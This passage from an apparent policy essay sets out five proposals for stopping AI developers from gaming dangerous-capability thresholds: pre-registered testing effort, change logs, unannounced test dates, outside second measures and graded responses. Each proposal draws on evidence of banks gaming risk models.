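1. **Fix the threshold and the testing effort in advance.** Mariathasan and colleagues estimated that banks' choice of method could lower reported risk by 10% to 50%. Testing effort gives AI developers similar freedom. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task from 20% to 40%. A test with 20 people in each group would detect this about four times in ten, while one with 100 in each would detect it more than nine times in ten. The developer should therefore state the number of participants, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts before it sees any results, and then publish every result.

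2. **Log every change, with the margin left at the time.** JPMorgan's case shows why the margin matters, since the unit that pressed for the new model was already over its limit. The log should record who asked for the change, their reasons and how close the latest model was to the threshold. When a test changes, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same model and report both. The log should also include known weaknesses that the developer has not fixed, because banks short of capital were less likely to move to tighter models.

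3. **Test on unannounced dates.** Naylor and colleagues found that banks just below a score boundary cut their derivatives more at year-end than other banks did, and averaging over many dates makes this more expensive. An outsider can choose the dates and test whichever version of the model the developer is using or training that day. If the outsider picks 4 weeks of the year at random, a developer that is over the limit in 13 weeks has about a 70% chance of facing a test in at least one of them.

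4. **Have outsiders run a second measure.** At JPMorgan, other limits still signalled the growing risk after the new model had halved VaR. For a perplexity limit, the second measure should cover the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning. The outsiders need enough access to test models that the developer uses only internally, and the developer should not be able to choose which of their results they publish.

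5. **Use graded responses.** Siedlarek and Wang found that bunching among US banks decreased after regulators replaced a single large step in the rules with several smaller ones. Loss limits that tighten in stages work on the same principle. A developer could face more frequent tests at 80% of a threshold, an outside review at 90% and restrictions on using the model at 100%, with stricter ones beyond that. Each stage needs a named person outside the development team who can enforce it, which National Australia Bank's limits lacked.
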